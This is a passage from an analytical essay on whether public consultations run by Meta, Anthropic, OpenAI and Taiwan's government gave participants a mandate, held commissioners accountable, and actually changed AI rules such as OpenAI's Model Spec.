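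About 99% of the text messages delivered produced no valid response, and the organisers cannot count that silence as consent to be represented by the people who did respond. Some recipients presumably had no interest, and others may have suspected that a message from a government number was a scam.

Compared with the opt-in panels, a lottery makes it harder for a commissioner or an organised interest to fill a panel with supporters. That is a reason for a public body to choose a lottery when it sets up a panel, but the panel's authority still has to come from the public body.

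### Advice without a mandate

A company doesn't need permission to ask for advice, and its advisers don't need to be elected. OpenAI described the grants as experiments that would complement government regulation, not replace it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* likewise says that organisers generally design public participation to complement representative government.

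Aviv Ovadya, who was an observer at Meta's metaverse forum, has since helped to develop a scale that shows how far this defence reaches. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rank arrangements by how much power an organisation hands over:

| Level | What the organisation hands over |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it decides alone |
| 1 | A chance to inform its decision, when and on what it likes |
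| 2 | The drafting of a complete rule, which it must adopt unless it vetoes or amends it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | A binding decision, provided it is feasible |
| 4 | Control over timing as well; set conditions automatically start a binding process |
| 5 | Control over when and how such processes take place, under a system of checks and balances |

The paper places both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1. Two of its 14 co-authors worked at Meta, so the rating did not come only from outsiders. The paper adds that Collective Constitutional AI could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles, and level 3 with a binding commitment to adopt the result.

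At level 1, the adviser defence works for all the company pilots and for Taiwan's assembly, as long as nobody presents the advice as the public's decision. Even training a model on the public constitution required no mandate, because it was a research model and its rules bound nobody.

But the defence that participants only advise undermines one of the reasons for holding the consultations. OpenAI launched its grants with the statement that no single company should dictate how AI behaves, yet if participants only advise, the company still makes the decision. Participants who made the decision themselves would need a mandate, and the defence would no longer apply to them. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a representative group will "ultimately decide on an outcome", but its grants asked for groups whose decisions would not be binding.

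A shareholder might argue that the company is entitled to decide, because its executives answer to its owners and a thousand strangers have no better claim to run the business. This seems right for something like a chatbot's tone, because users can change the setting or leave. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most such choices themselves. They see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision burdens outsiders who cannot reasonably avoid its effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. For example, a job applicant whose prospective employer screens people with a chatbot cannot switch to a different model and has no vote at the shareholders' meeting.

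Moving up the scale would give participants more power but no more authority from the public. If Meta bound itself to adopt whatever 1,545 people decided, the other residents of the four countries would be subject to rules made by participants instead of executives, and they would have chosen neither. That might well be an improvement, especially if the sample was good. But the missing mandate would also matter more, because the participants could no longer say that they were only advising. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to a poorly informed or unrepresentative process can lock an organisation into a bad decision.

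Meta has no body that both holds power and resembles the public. The Oversight Board has power over individual posts, and Ovadya and colleagues put its rulings at level 4 on their scale, but they note that the board was not designed to be representative. Meta's forums are meant to be representative but can only inform the company's decisions. Neither body has a mandate from Meta's users.

### Authority from an elected government

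The opinion piece on Democracy Technologies argues that enforceable rules for an industry should come from a process convened by a parliament or government, and compares OpenAI's grants to an oil company paying for a consultation on how to regulate oil. This objection doesn't apply to Taiwan's assembly, because a government ministry convened it. Voters elect the president, who appoints the premier, who recommends the ministers. The legislature can question ministers and remove the premier with a vote of no confidence. The ministry therefore has public authority to investigate a problem, and it can ask a panel of citizens to help.

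The third premise of the argument against a mandate is therefore at least partly false for Taiwan, because the participants had a public body's authority to advise it. The ministry could authorise 447 people to recommend measures against false information, but the legislature would still have to make any law. A ministry can delegate only the powers it has, and this one had no power to appoint a second parliament, so its larger claim about national governance does not follow.

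The ministry's accountability to voters was also rather weak by March 2024. Tang was an appointed digital minister. Voters had elected a new president in January, and the cabinet left office in May, although the same party kept the presidency. Voters who disliked how the ministry ran the assembly could have held that party responsible at a later election, but only by weighing the assembly against everything else the government had done.

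The 95 people at the 2023 workshops, mostly volunteers, had the same kind of permission to advise the same ministry as the 447 in the later assembly. Selecting the assembly by lottery made it a better guide to public opinion but did not give it a stronger mandate, because authority from a ministry does not depend on the quality of the sample.

CIP is not a public authority, so partnership with it could not give Anthropic or OpenAI a mandate they lacked, even though CIP describes its assemblies as democratic. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's grant programme, reaches a similar conclusion in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She wants companies to use their reach for a worldwide consultation, but she thinks citizens' assemblies need public authorities to give them official standing, funding and a commitment to act.

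Public commissioners also have limited authority when the product is global. Taiwan's government can act for Taiwanese voters, but it has no authority from the Indonesians or Kenyans who use the same chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues add that governments may be undemocratic, and that companies can act faster and know more about the systems. Those are good reasons for companies to consult people, but being faster and better informed doesn't give a company the public's consent.

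### Could approval come later?

Landemore accepts that a consultation through AI platforms would have limited legitimacy, but compares it to early democratic constitutions, most of which men wrote without women. Later generations corrected the exclusion instead of declaring the texts void. On this view, a flawed start need not invalidate the result if the people left out can later change it.

Ovadya (2024) offers a more general defence in *Democracy as Approximation*, arguing that every real democracy only approximates an ideal. This is a good reason not to hold a pilot to a standard that no parliament meets. But the company pilots included no act of authorisation, not even a weak one such as an election with low turnout, so they did not approximate a mandate.

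The historical comparison is more useful as advice about what to do next. Constitutions that excluded women provided for legislatures and amendment procedures, through which campaigners eventually won the vote. The public constitution of 2023 had no way for Americans to ratify or amend it. Under Landemore's own plan, citizens' assemblies, combined where possible with referendums, could ratify, amend or replace the first draft. Until something like that happens, the people left out have only the company's word that they will get another chance.

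### Participants who answered to nobody

Participants did not have to explain themselves to the populations they resembled. A Spaniard who disliked the forum's support for personalised chatbots could not find out which participants had changed their minds, ask them why, or vote them out.

There is a good case for not making participants answer individually to the public. People speak more honestly if they do not expect strangers to track them down, and secret ballots protect voters for the same reason. Ovadya and colleagues outline a model citizens' assembly on AI for the British government in which the organisers publish the recommendations and open the data to outsiders, but keep identifiable voting records private. The assembly gives its reasons collectively, so outsiders can examine the arguments without pursuing individual members.

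This kind of privacy is easy to accept when participants have little power. It also means that someone else must be accountable for the result. In every pilot the obvious candidate is the commissioner, which chose the procedure and decided what to do with participants' answers.

### What the commissioners owed

The clearest obligations were to the companies. OpenAI required each grant team to publish a report by 20 October 2023 and to release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI could enforce these terms because it controlled the grants. The projects' participants had no equivalent power over OpenAI.

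OpenAI reports that, on average, 85% of participants in the Collective Dialogues supported a clause saying the chosen policy should be "expanded on and updated regularly" as AI and people's understanding of it developed. They were in effect asking for a continuing process, but they could not require OpenAI to provide one. At level 4 of the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose, a trigger fixed in advance would have started the next round.

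The observer from Democracy Technologies at Meta's 2023 forum found that some participants did not understand why Meta was consulting them or what would happen to the results. Public bodies usually formally agree with participants on follow-up, even if they promise only to consider the recommendations. Meta had made no specific commitment in advance. Kris Rose, its head of governance insights, said that how to hold a company to its word was "a fair question", and insisted that Meta's commitment was real. A sincere commitment would make a good response more likely, but participants would still have no remedy if Meta never responded.

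CIP did better in its risk assembly. OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the findings and respond, so the participants knew who was supposed to reply, but the agreement included no penalty for a poor answer.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with nine people at AI companies and three outside experts, held between September 2022 and January 2023. It concludes that participation in these companies gave participants no decision-making power. One interviewee recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. That instruction concerned a single project at an unnamed company, and the interviews took place before the AI pilots, so it is not evidence that Meta or OpenAI did the same. But it shows that a commissioner can ask for a different answer when it alone decides whether a consultation has finished.

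The sample was small, and Groves and colleagues chose many interviewees for their interest in public participation. That selection probably strengthens the finding, since these employees were the most likely to know of successful examples. The interviewees described consulting experts as the usual practice, so the pilots were an advance in that they at least asked ordinary people.

### Publication without consequences

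The companies published far more about their pilots than the interviews by Groves and colleagues would suggest. The interviewees saw little reason for companies to report on such work, and one feared giving away intellectual property. Anthropic released vote counts and editing decisions in enough detail for an outsider to recalculate a statement's score. OpenAI released code from the grants and data from its 2025 survey. Meta leaves the publication of its forum results to Stanford, which makes it harder for Meta to withhold an unwelcome finding, but Stanford also designed the events, so it is not an outside auditor. Meta also let the observer from Democracy Technologies read live transcripts of the discussions and see how long each participant had spoken.

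Published reasons for rejecting proposals are rarer than published data, though they are closer to what accountability requires. OpenAI's 2025 survey went further than most in providing them. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, OpenAI turned disagreements between participants and its Model Spec into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Participants can judge those reasons against their own. But OpenAI ruled on the objections to its own document, and participants could not appeal its decisions.

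Publication can still lead to consequences indirectly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as a public reference point for criticising the company's approach. A critic might find that a model breaks a published rule, a newspaper might report it, and customers might leave or a regulator might investigate. This is an advantage over secret rules, because outsiders can hold the company to its own stated standard.

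Each of those steps can fail, however. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that five years of bad headlines about technology companies had not affected share prices or revenue. Ovadya and colleagues point out that customers may find it hard to switch when an AI system is built into their devices and services. Even a critic who is entirely right may still get no reply. Anthropic was free to ignore Landemore when she publicly urged it in 2026 to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to Claude's users. A small internal team had written the latest version with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself.

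Publication therefore meets only the first part of the accountability test. It gives people the information they need to demand an explanation, but no right to receive one and no power to impose a penalty. Taiwan's ministry was the only commissioner with a regular overseer that could require an explanation and impose a penalty, because legislators could summon the minister and vote against the government. But they would have acted for voters in general, and the 447 participants had no special right to start the process.

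The British model that Ovadya and colleagues describe is meant to narrow this gap. A hundred citizens deliberate for 60 hours, and the government promises beforehand to reply publicly, put the recommendations before Parliament, and implement those it accepts as far as possible. Members of Parliament can then compare the reply with the promise. But Ovadya and colleagues concede that the government largely decides whether to keep its word, and that it may not be clear for years whether it has.

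A company could make the same promises, but it would still choose whether to make them. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab that runs Meta's forums, strongly supports the forums but accepts this limit. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), she writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and calls on policymakers to create frameworks that encourage public deliberation. Encouragement would make consultations more common, but to make companies answerable, a framework would also need to name a body that could demand reasons and act if they were inadequate.

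That body would have to last longer than a weekend. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and too little on enduring publics that shape how people act together. A trade union or consumers' association can return a year later to ask what a company did, and can organise its members if the answer is poor. The 1,545 people in Meta's 2023 forum took part as individuals, in separate online rooms, and afterwards had no organisation through which to question Meta.

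## Whether the results were acted on

Participants could not make OpenAI or Meta act on the results of a consultation, though the companies could choose to. Substantive representation depends on whether different answers would have led to a different decision. The evidence for that is uptake, meaning what the commissioner changed because of the input.

OpenAI's August 2025 survey has the clearest record because the company described how it handled the answers and publishes the document it was considering changing.

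### From rankings to proposed rules

The roughly 1,000 participants came from 19 countries. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population, so US residents were overrepresented by a factor of about eight. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement introduced selection bias and calls the work an early-stage experiment.

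Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts that a user might send to a chatbot, but did not review the Model Spec itself. For each prompt, participants ranked four AI-written answers, gave their reasons, and rated a list of criteria for a good answer. According to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the prompts covered 12 parts of the February 2025 Spec on which people could reasonably differ, including fairness, empathy, erotica and targeted political persuasion.

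OpenAI compared participants' rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. The rankings from this "Model Spec Ranker" agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

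The 80% figure would be the same if OpenAI had ignored every participant, so it is not evidence of influence. It is also hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, as Hitzig and colleagues do in their later study, random guessing would score 50%. The ranker's earlier training included human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants partly because it could predict what people like, whatever the Spec contained. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would test this. If it still agreed with participants 78% of the time, the Spec would explain very little of the agreement.

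OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In the first, a reasoning model examined cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The automated method can process far more answers, but it depends on how the ranker interprets the Spec. A disagreement may mean that the Spec conflicts with participants' views or that the ranker has misinterpreted it, and an amendment that improves agreement could be fixing either problem.

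In an internal review, staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that could not be identified from the rankings, such as mass manipulation.

### What changed in the Model Spec

The clearest adopted change concerns political content. OpenAI did not adopt what participants wanted in two other areas.

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Model Spec of October 2025 |
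|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate | Adopted | Allows it, in new wording |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting | Forbids it |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, pending research and product work | Forbids it, except in contexts such as science, history, news and art |

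OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the survey, reproduces the political rule before and after the change. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new one allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies to any politician, party or campaign. Almost the same wording appears in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), so the path from the survey to the text is well documented.

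It is less clear how much the survey changed OpenAI's policy. OpenAI distinguishes changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted something that the Spec's principles already supported. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the political amendment as a clarification. If that is right, OpenAI already meant to let its models write a speech for a named candidate, and the survey showed that the wording was unclear. The survey probably caused the edit, but if participants had disliked such speeches, OpenAI might well have kept allowing them.

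Two other passages in the October Spec match subjects from the survey. One is an example in which a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful, and a refusal counts as a violation. Criticism of pseudoscience was one of the areas where participants and the ranker had disagreed. Under the other passage, the model should respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI reports that its researcher had inferred from a conversation in the survey that participants would value this, while the automated method had missed it.

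Neither passage has a note on its origin, and OpenAI had other reasons to write the one on suicide. The day before the company published the survey, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it over his conversations with ChatGPT. The survey may have contributed to the passage, but the timing can't show that it did.

OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It accepts that its interpretation may not match their intent, and that it could only be sure by going back to ask them about the proposed change and its effects. This was feasible, since Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants for a follow-up study and had them rank new answers. The same people could have read the old and new wording of the political rule and said which they preferred.

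The last step is getting models to follow the Spec. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of what its models do, and training can fail to produce the intended behaviour. In March 2026 it released a set of tests and charted how well its models complied with each section of the Spec. Those section scores are too broad to show the effect of editing one sentence. A better check would be to give models trained before and after the edit the same request for a campaign speech and count the refusals.

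OpenAI has also credited public input in more general terms. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and reports that early insights "directly informed some modifications". A year later, the company attributed many changes to public feedback, in which it included feedback forms and published criticism as well as democratic inputs. Outsiders can test such claims only by matching a particular change to a particular source.

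### Where OpenAI overruled the participants

An example in the October Spec helps explain the refusal to produce tailored political content. A 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but should not tailor its persuasion to him. If it did, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

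A participant ranking answers to this prompt would see a man asking for help with his own vote and might reasonably prefer the tailored answer. The danger comes from thousands of people making the same request about somebody else's vote, which the conversation does not show. OpenAI designed its survey to capture preferences on specific prompts and did not ask participants to consider effects across society. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* reflects the same concern by prohibiting individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one first.

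Pitkin allows representatives to go against people's wishes when doing so is in those people's interest. This refusal fits that exception fairly well, because voters have an interest in not being targets of mass manipulation. But the participants never got to consider this reason. OpenAI could have explained the danger and asked them to rank the same answers again. If most had changed their minds, the refusal would have had public support. If not, OpenAI would at least have known that it was overruling people who understood the risk.

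Both refusals concern rules that users cannot override. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a public proposal the higher the rule stands in the Spec's order of authority. This is sensible for a rule against helping to build weapons, which should not be removed because of a thousand people's rankings. But it means that the public has the least influence over rules that users cannot change for themselves, such as the ban on erotica, and more over defaults such as tone, which users can already change by asking the chatbot.

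Users and developers also influenced OpenAI's plans for that ban, which the company had wanted to relax before the survey. According to a comment in the Spec, many of them asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024, and OpenAI was exploring how to provide one. A large share of the survey's participants also supported relaxing the ban, but OpenAI deferred the change because it needed better safeguards.

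Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the chief executive defended the decision against critics. The company had already been moving in that direction, so the decision looks more like agreement with the survey than a result of it. Someone who knew only about the survey and the announcement could easily think the survey had led to the decision.

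OpenAI then shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026, after two delays, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

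Survey participants supported erotica, but OpenAI did not release the feature, partly because staff, advisers and investors opposed it. The opponents may have been right. OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent, and a well-informed public might also have wanted the delay. Still, staff and investors could hold up a product the company had already announced, while participants had no comparable power to get one released.

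### What the dataset preserves

OpenAI published the survey data, so other researchers and companies can use it even where OpenAI did not. In January 2026 it added CoVal, a collection of criteria. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After the team removed unusable entries, CoVal had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

CoVal comes in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting views, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full version includes one criterion that the answer should state a clear moral objection and another that it should keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The core version includes neither. Its criteria are that the answer should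 warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, make the business case for women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of participants' dominant perspectives. A company that used only that version would miss the disagreement about whether a chatbot should express moral disapproval. The full version does better on the test for representation of perspectives, at least for the views of people in the sample.

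The researchers also use the criteria to score a model's answers. If an answer satisfies a set *S* of the criteria in the full version, its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \in S} \bar{r}_j \, n_j^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{r}_j$ is the average rating of criterion *j*, $n_j$ is the number of people who rated it, and *M* is the highest total any answer could achieve. A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

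This rule stops one enthusiast from having too much influence, but it puts participants' own ideas at a disadvantage. Nobody else saw the criteria that a participant added, so each was rated only by the person who wrote it. In CIP's risk assembly, where people could vote on one another's suggestions, the five highest-ranked statements came from participants. OpenAI's survey could not measure whether any of its participants' ideas were equally popular.

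Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with the 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. When two answers to the same prompt had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. They worked for new participants as well as returning ones, so the criteria reflect more than the tastes of the people who wrote them.

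OpenAI could use these scores to find where its models depart from what participants wanted. Hitzig and colleagues already use them to compare models in the GPT-5 family. They caution that a higher score is not always better, since the criteria reflect the crowd's biases and may conflict with safety or intellectual freedom. The dataset will become evidence of uptake if OpenAI changes a model because of a gap the scores revealed.

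### One principle in Claude

Anthropic trained only a research model on the public constitution that it produced with CIP in 2023. But the model card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with its commercial Claude 3 models in March 2024 describes an added principle that encourages respect for disability rights. It attributes the principle to the Collective Constitutional AI research.

Anthropic adopted a principle on access for people with disabilities and credited the consultation, which is good evidence that the public input had influence. The public constitution had emphasised such access more than Anthropic's own did. If participants had rejected the statements about disability, the company would have had no such principle to adopt from the research. The change also reached a product that people used, whereas OpenAI's documented edit was to a description of intended behaviour.

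Anthropic nevertheless added only one principle from a list of 75, and it chose which one. The model card does not isolate the principle's effect, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude 3 treated disabled users differently because of it. The choice was also easy, since few customers object to a chatbot that respects disability rights. Adopting a principle that Anthropic disliked or that went against its interests would have been a stronger sign of responsiveness.

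The constitution that replaced Anthropic's list in January 2026 reports no public consultation. Its more general language could easily still cover respect for disabled people. But public consultation did not become a regular part of how Anthropic writes its rules, even though the experiment had shown that the company could train a model on public input.

### Meta's mute tool

Meta promises to publish updates on what it does with forum results. The March 2026 version of its page, from more than two years after the first AI forum, lists one product change. Meta credits its metaverse forum with "a direct role" in adding mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools for people who build public worlds in Horizon, its virtual-reality platform.

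The example shows that Meta can name a feature, the forum behind it and the people who can use it. The page has no comparable entry for the AI forums of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Meta explains that the forums often deal with long-term questions and that the results may affect many decisions over time.

Even if Meta's AI products now match the forum results, the forum may not be the reason. Participants in 2023 preferred chatbots to use past conversations only if users know about it and can see and delete their history. European data protection law already requires companies to tell people how they use personal data, let them see their own data and, in many cases, delete it on request. So Meta already had a legal reason in Germany and Spain to do much of what the forum recommended, and Brazil has a similar law. To show that the forum mattered, Meta would need to point to something it did beyond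 these requirements, or to a plan it dropped after seeing the results.

The best tests of whether a company acted on the results are proposals on which participants' views conflicted with its commercial interests. German participants, for example, mostly opposed using people's online activity to personalise a chatbot's answers, while Brazilian participants supported it. If Meta had personalised its assistant less in Germany than in Brazil and cited the forum as the reason, that would be strong evidence that it had listened to both groups, because companies normally prefer to build one product for everyone.

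### Taiwan's advertising law

The most ambitious claim of influence is for Taiwan's March 2024 assembly. In July 2024 the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which requires large online advertising platforms to verify who places advertisements and disclose who pays for them. Tang, the former minister, presents the law as a result of the assembly, saying that the ministry took the participants' ideas to the technology companies and that legislation followed within months.

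The sequence of events fits that account. Participants had also supported a greater role for platforms in detecting and labelling AI-generated content, and the Act requires platforms to disclose when advertisements use deepfakes. The law binds companies that would have preferred weaker rules, and none of the company pilots was followed by anything with comparable force.

But the central idea was older than the assembly. In 2023, Taiwan had amended its securities investment law to require online investment advertisements to identify who placed them and who paid for them. The new Act extended that approach to a wider range of advertisements. The cabinet approved the bill by May 2024, less than two months after the assembly. A government is more likely to write a bill that quickly if officials have already done much of the work. Online fraud was costing Taiwanese victims large sums, and celebrities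 whose faces appeared in fake advertisements were demanding action.

Taiwan would therefore probably have passed some law against fraudulent advertising without the assembly. The participants may have given ministers the confidence to include tougher duties, or made it harder for the platforms to argue that the public would see such rules as censorship. In either case, the assembly would have influenced the content and speed of a law that was already likely. Comparing a draft from before 23 March with the bill in May would show whether the duties became stricter after the assembly. If they did, records of the ministry's meetings with the platforms might show whether officials used the participants' votes to argue for the change.

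### The charge of participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing", modelled on "greenwashing", for consultations that make it look as if the public shaped a decision when it did not. The charge can apply even when the staff who run a forum are sincere, because the company can still overstate the public's influence in its publicity.

The charge holds only if the company presented the exercise as giving the public influence and the exercise gave them little or none. It does not fit Anthropic's 2023 experiment well, because the company called it research and later adopted one of its principles. It fits OpenAI's survey only in part. OpenAI published the changes it refused as well as those it adopted, which a company interested only in appearances would have little reason to do. But the headline result of 80% agreement could easily lead readers to think the public had approved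 the Spec, when participants had not read it.

Meta writes that its AI forums "ultimately inform the development of our products and policies", but the example it gives is from the metaverse. There is no documented change from the AI forums, so the only evidence that they gave the public influence over Meta's AI is the company's word.

A consultation that has no effect can provide only symbolic representation through its relationship with the commissioner, and the pilots have not established even that. The commissioners have published no evidence that people in Brazil or the United States have heard of these exercises and accept the participants as standing for them. OpenAI calls greater legitimacy a key goal of its survey but concedes that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough of it. OpenAI could test this by describing the process to a new sample of the public and asking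 whether they consider it a fair way to set the rules.

One defence against the charge is that the pilots were experiments. This works well for a first attempt, because a team still learning how to collect opinions has good reason not to rewrite its rules around the first results. But if the pilots were experiments, successful methods should eventually become part of how the company makes decisions. OpenAI's record gives the defence some support, since the grants led to a permanent team, and the team's survey led to at least one amendment. But the survey's participants worked alone, even though OpenAI had included discussion in its definition of a democratic process, and two years after the grants the company was still describing its work as an early-stage experiment. The defence is weaker for Meta, which began its forums in 2022 and has repeated them with much the same method.

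The other reply is that influence can be slow and informal. An engineer who watches a forum may argue for a privacy setting in a meeting a year later, without mentioning where the idea came from. This surely happens in some cases, so the lack of a published update doesn't prove the forum had no effect. But people who took part in a successful project tend to remember their own contribution as important, so staff recollections alone would be weak support. Better evidence would be a design document that cites the forum, or a record of a decision to drop a feature because participants disliked it.

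A company could produce much stronger evidence that a forum influenced its decisions by recording its plans beforehand. Suppose Meta wrote down its intended policy on each of 38 proposals, left the document with an outside auditor, and then held the forum. If participants agreed with the plan on 30 proposals, evidence of influence would come mainly from the other eight. Companies change some plans anyway, so the auditor would need to compare reversal rates for the two groups a year later. If Meta had reversed three of the 30 plans that participants supported and five of the eight they opposed, the rates would be 10% and 63%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. If it had reversed only one of the eight, the forum would probably have made little difference.
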